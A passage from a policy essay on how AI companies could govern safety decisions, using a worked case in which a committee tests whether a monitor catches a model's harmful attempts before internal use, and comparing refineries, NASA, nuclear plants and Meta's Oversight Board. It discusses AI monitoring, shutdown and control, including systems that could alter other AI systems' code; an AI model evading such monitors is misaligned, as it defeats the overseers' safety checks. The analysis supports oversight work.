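The answer depends on what share of attempts the monitor catches, which nobody has measured, so the committee orders the test. It decides in advance that the monitor must catch at least 99.5%. To show this with 95% confidence, engineers must stage about 600 attempts and the monitor must catch them all. It does, and researchers start using the model on day 8.

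The delay cost $16 million, of which $6 million was for the test and $10 million was for five days of argument. If the assessor had been able to order the test herself on day 0, the results would have arrived before the committee met. So an assessor with stop authority also needs her own engineers and a budget for tests.

The committee's guess about accidents could easily be wrong. If only one missed attempt in 10,000 caused an accident, the model would be worth using even with a monitor that caught 99% of attempts. The calculation also leaves out harm to other people, which would be a reason for a stricter limit.

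When OpenAI accepts a risk under its framework, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. The same practice would help here after day 8. The approval could lapse if researchers gave the model new tools or the monitor's performance fell. Internal auditors would not rule on the dispute, but they could later check that the model had stayed off during the appeal.

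### Where an AI company differs from a refinery

BP attached more than 500 safety specialists to its operating units, but an AI company would struggle to find that many people who can judge a frontier model. AVERI, a new institute promoting independent audits, was raising money for only 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

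NASA's discipline warrant holders, who each covered one subject across the agency, are a better template. Someone who understands cyberattacks could assess every model the company builds, while ordinary auditors check access controls and incident procedures. British nuclear operators also lend one another inspectors, but rival AI companies may not want to show each other unreleased models.

AI companies often pay staff partly in shares. This is better than a bonus for launching on time, because an employee who owns 0.01% of the company bears 0.01% of both the cost of a delay and the loss from an accident, so she would launch at roughly the same level of risk as the company would. But if she has $2 million in shares and plans to sell them next month, a delay that lowers the share price by 1% costs her $20,000, while an accident next year costs her nothing.

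Removing production bonuses, as Hopkins proposes, would not affect shares an assessor already owns. The company could pay new assessors in cash and make existing ones keep their shares for several years after each approval. Neither measure would make assessors responsible for harm to the public that the company never pays for.

A nuclear plant's system of formal letters could take 150 days to reach the chief executive, which is far too slow for models that change within weeks. The qualified person's signature on each batch of medicine works better, but a batch doesn't change once it is made, and engineers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools after the assessor has signed. The company therefore needs a rule about which changes cancel the signature.

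A signature before sale also comes too late if a model can do harm inside the company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and Pistillo, 2025) expects developers to be the first users of the most advanced systems, and found little sign of governance for that use. Hold points like those at a nuclear plant fit this problem because they apply before the hazardous activity starts.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that no single checkpoint can capture the risk from a system that can call on other AI systems, change their code and launch training runs. Besides checkpoints, an AI company needs continuous monitoring, an automatic shutdown that works, and staff on duty who are allowed to stop a model without asking first.

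These designs are hardest to apply to an AI company whose founders have unusual control. At BP and NASA, disputes go up to the chief executive or Administrator, but this gives little protection if that person is pushing to go ahead. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman took over the company's ChatGPT product business in July 2026, so an appeal about a launch could pass from him to another founder, Sam Altman. The final appeal should therefore go to a board committee that the founders do not appoint.

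Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, would go further. They sit on the board that Meta set up to review its decisions about online content. They want overseers who can bind the company, control their own membership and rely on funding it cannot withdraw. These are sensible protections, but Meta loses much less by restoring a post than an AI company would lose by stopping a new model.

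Even a board with strong legal powers may be unable to use them. Schuett recounts that OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, but some then had to resign after internal criticism and a public outcry. A committee is more likely to keep one model off for three days while engineers test a monitor, because this leaves the chief executive in charge and gives employees little reason to revolt.
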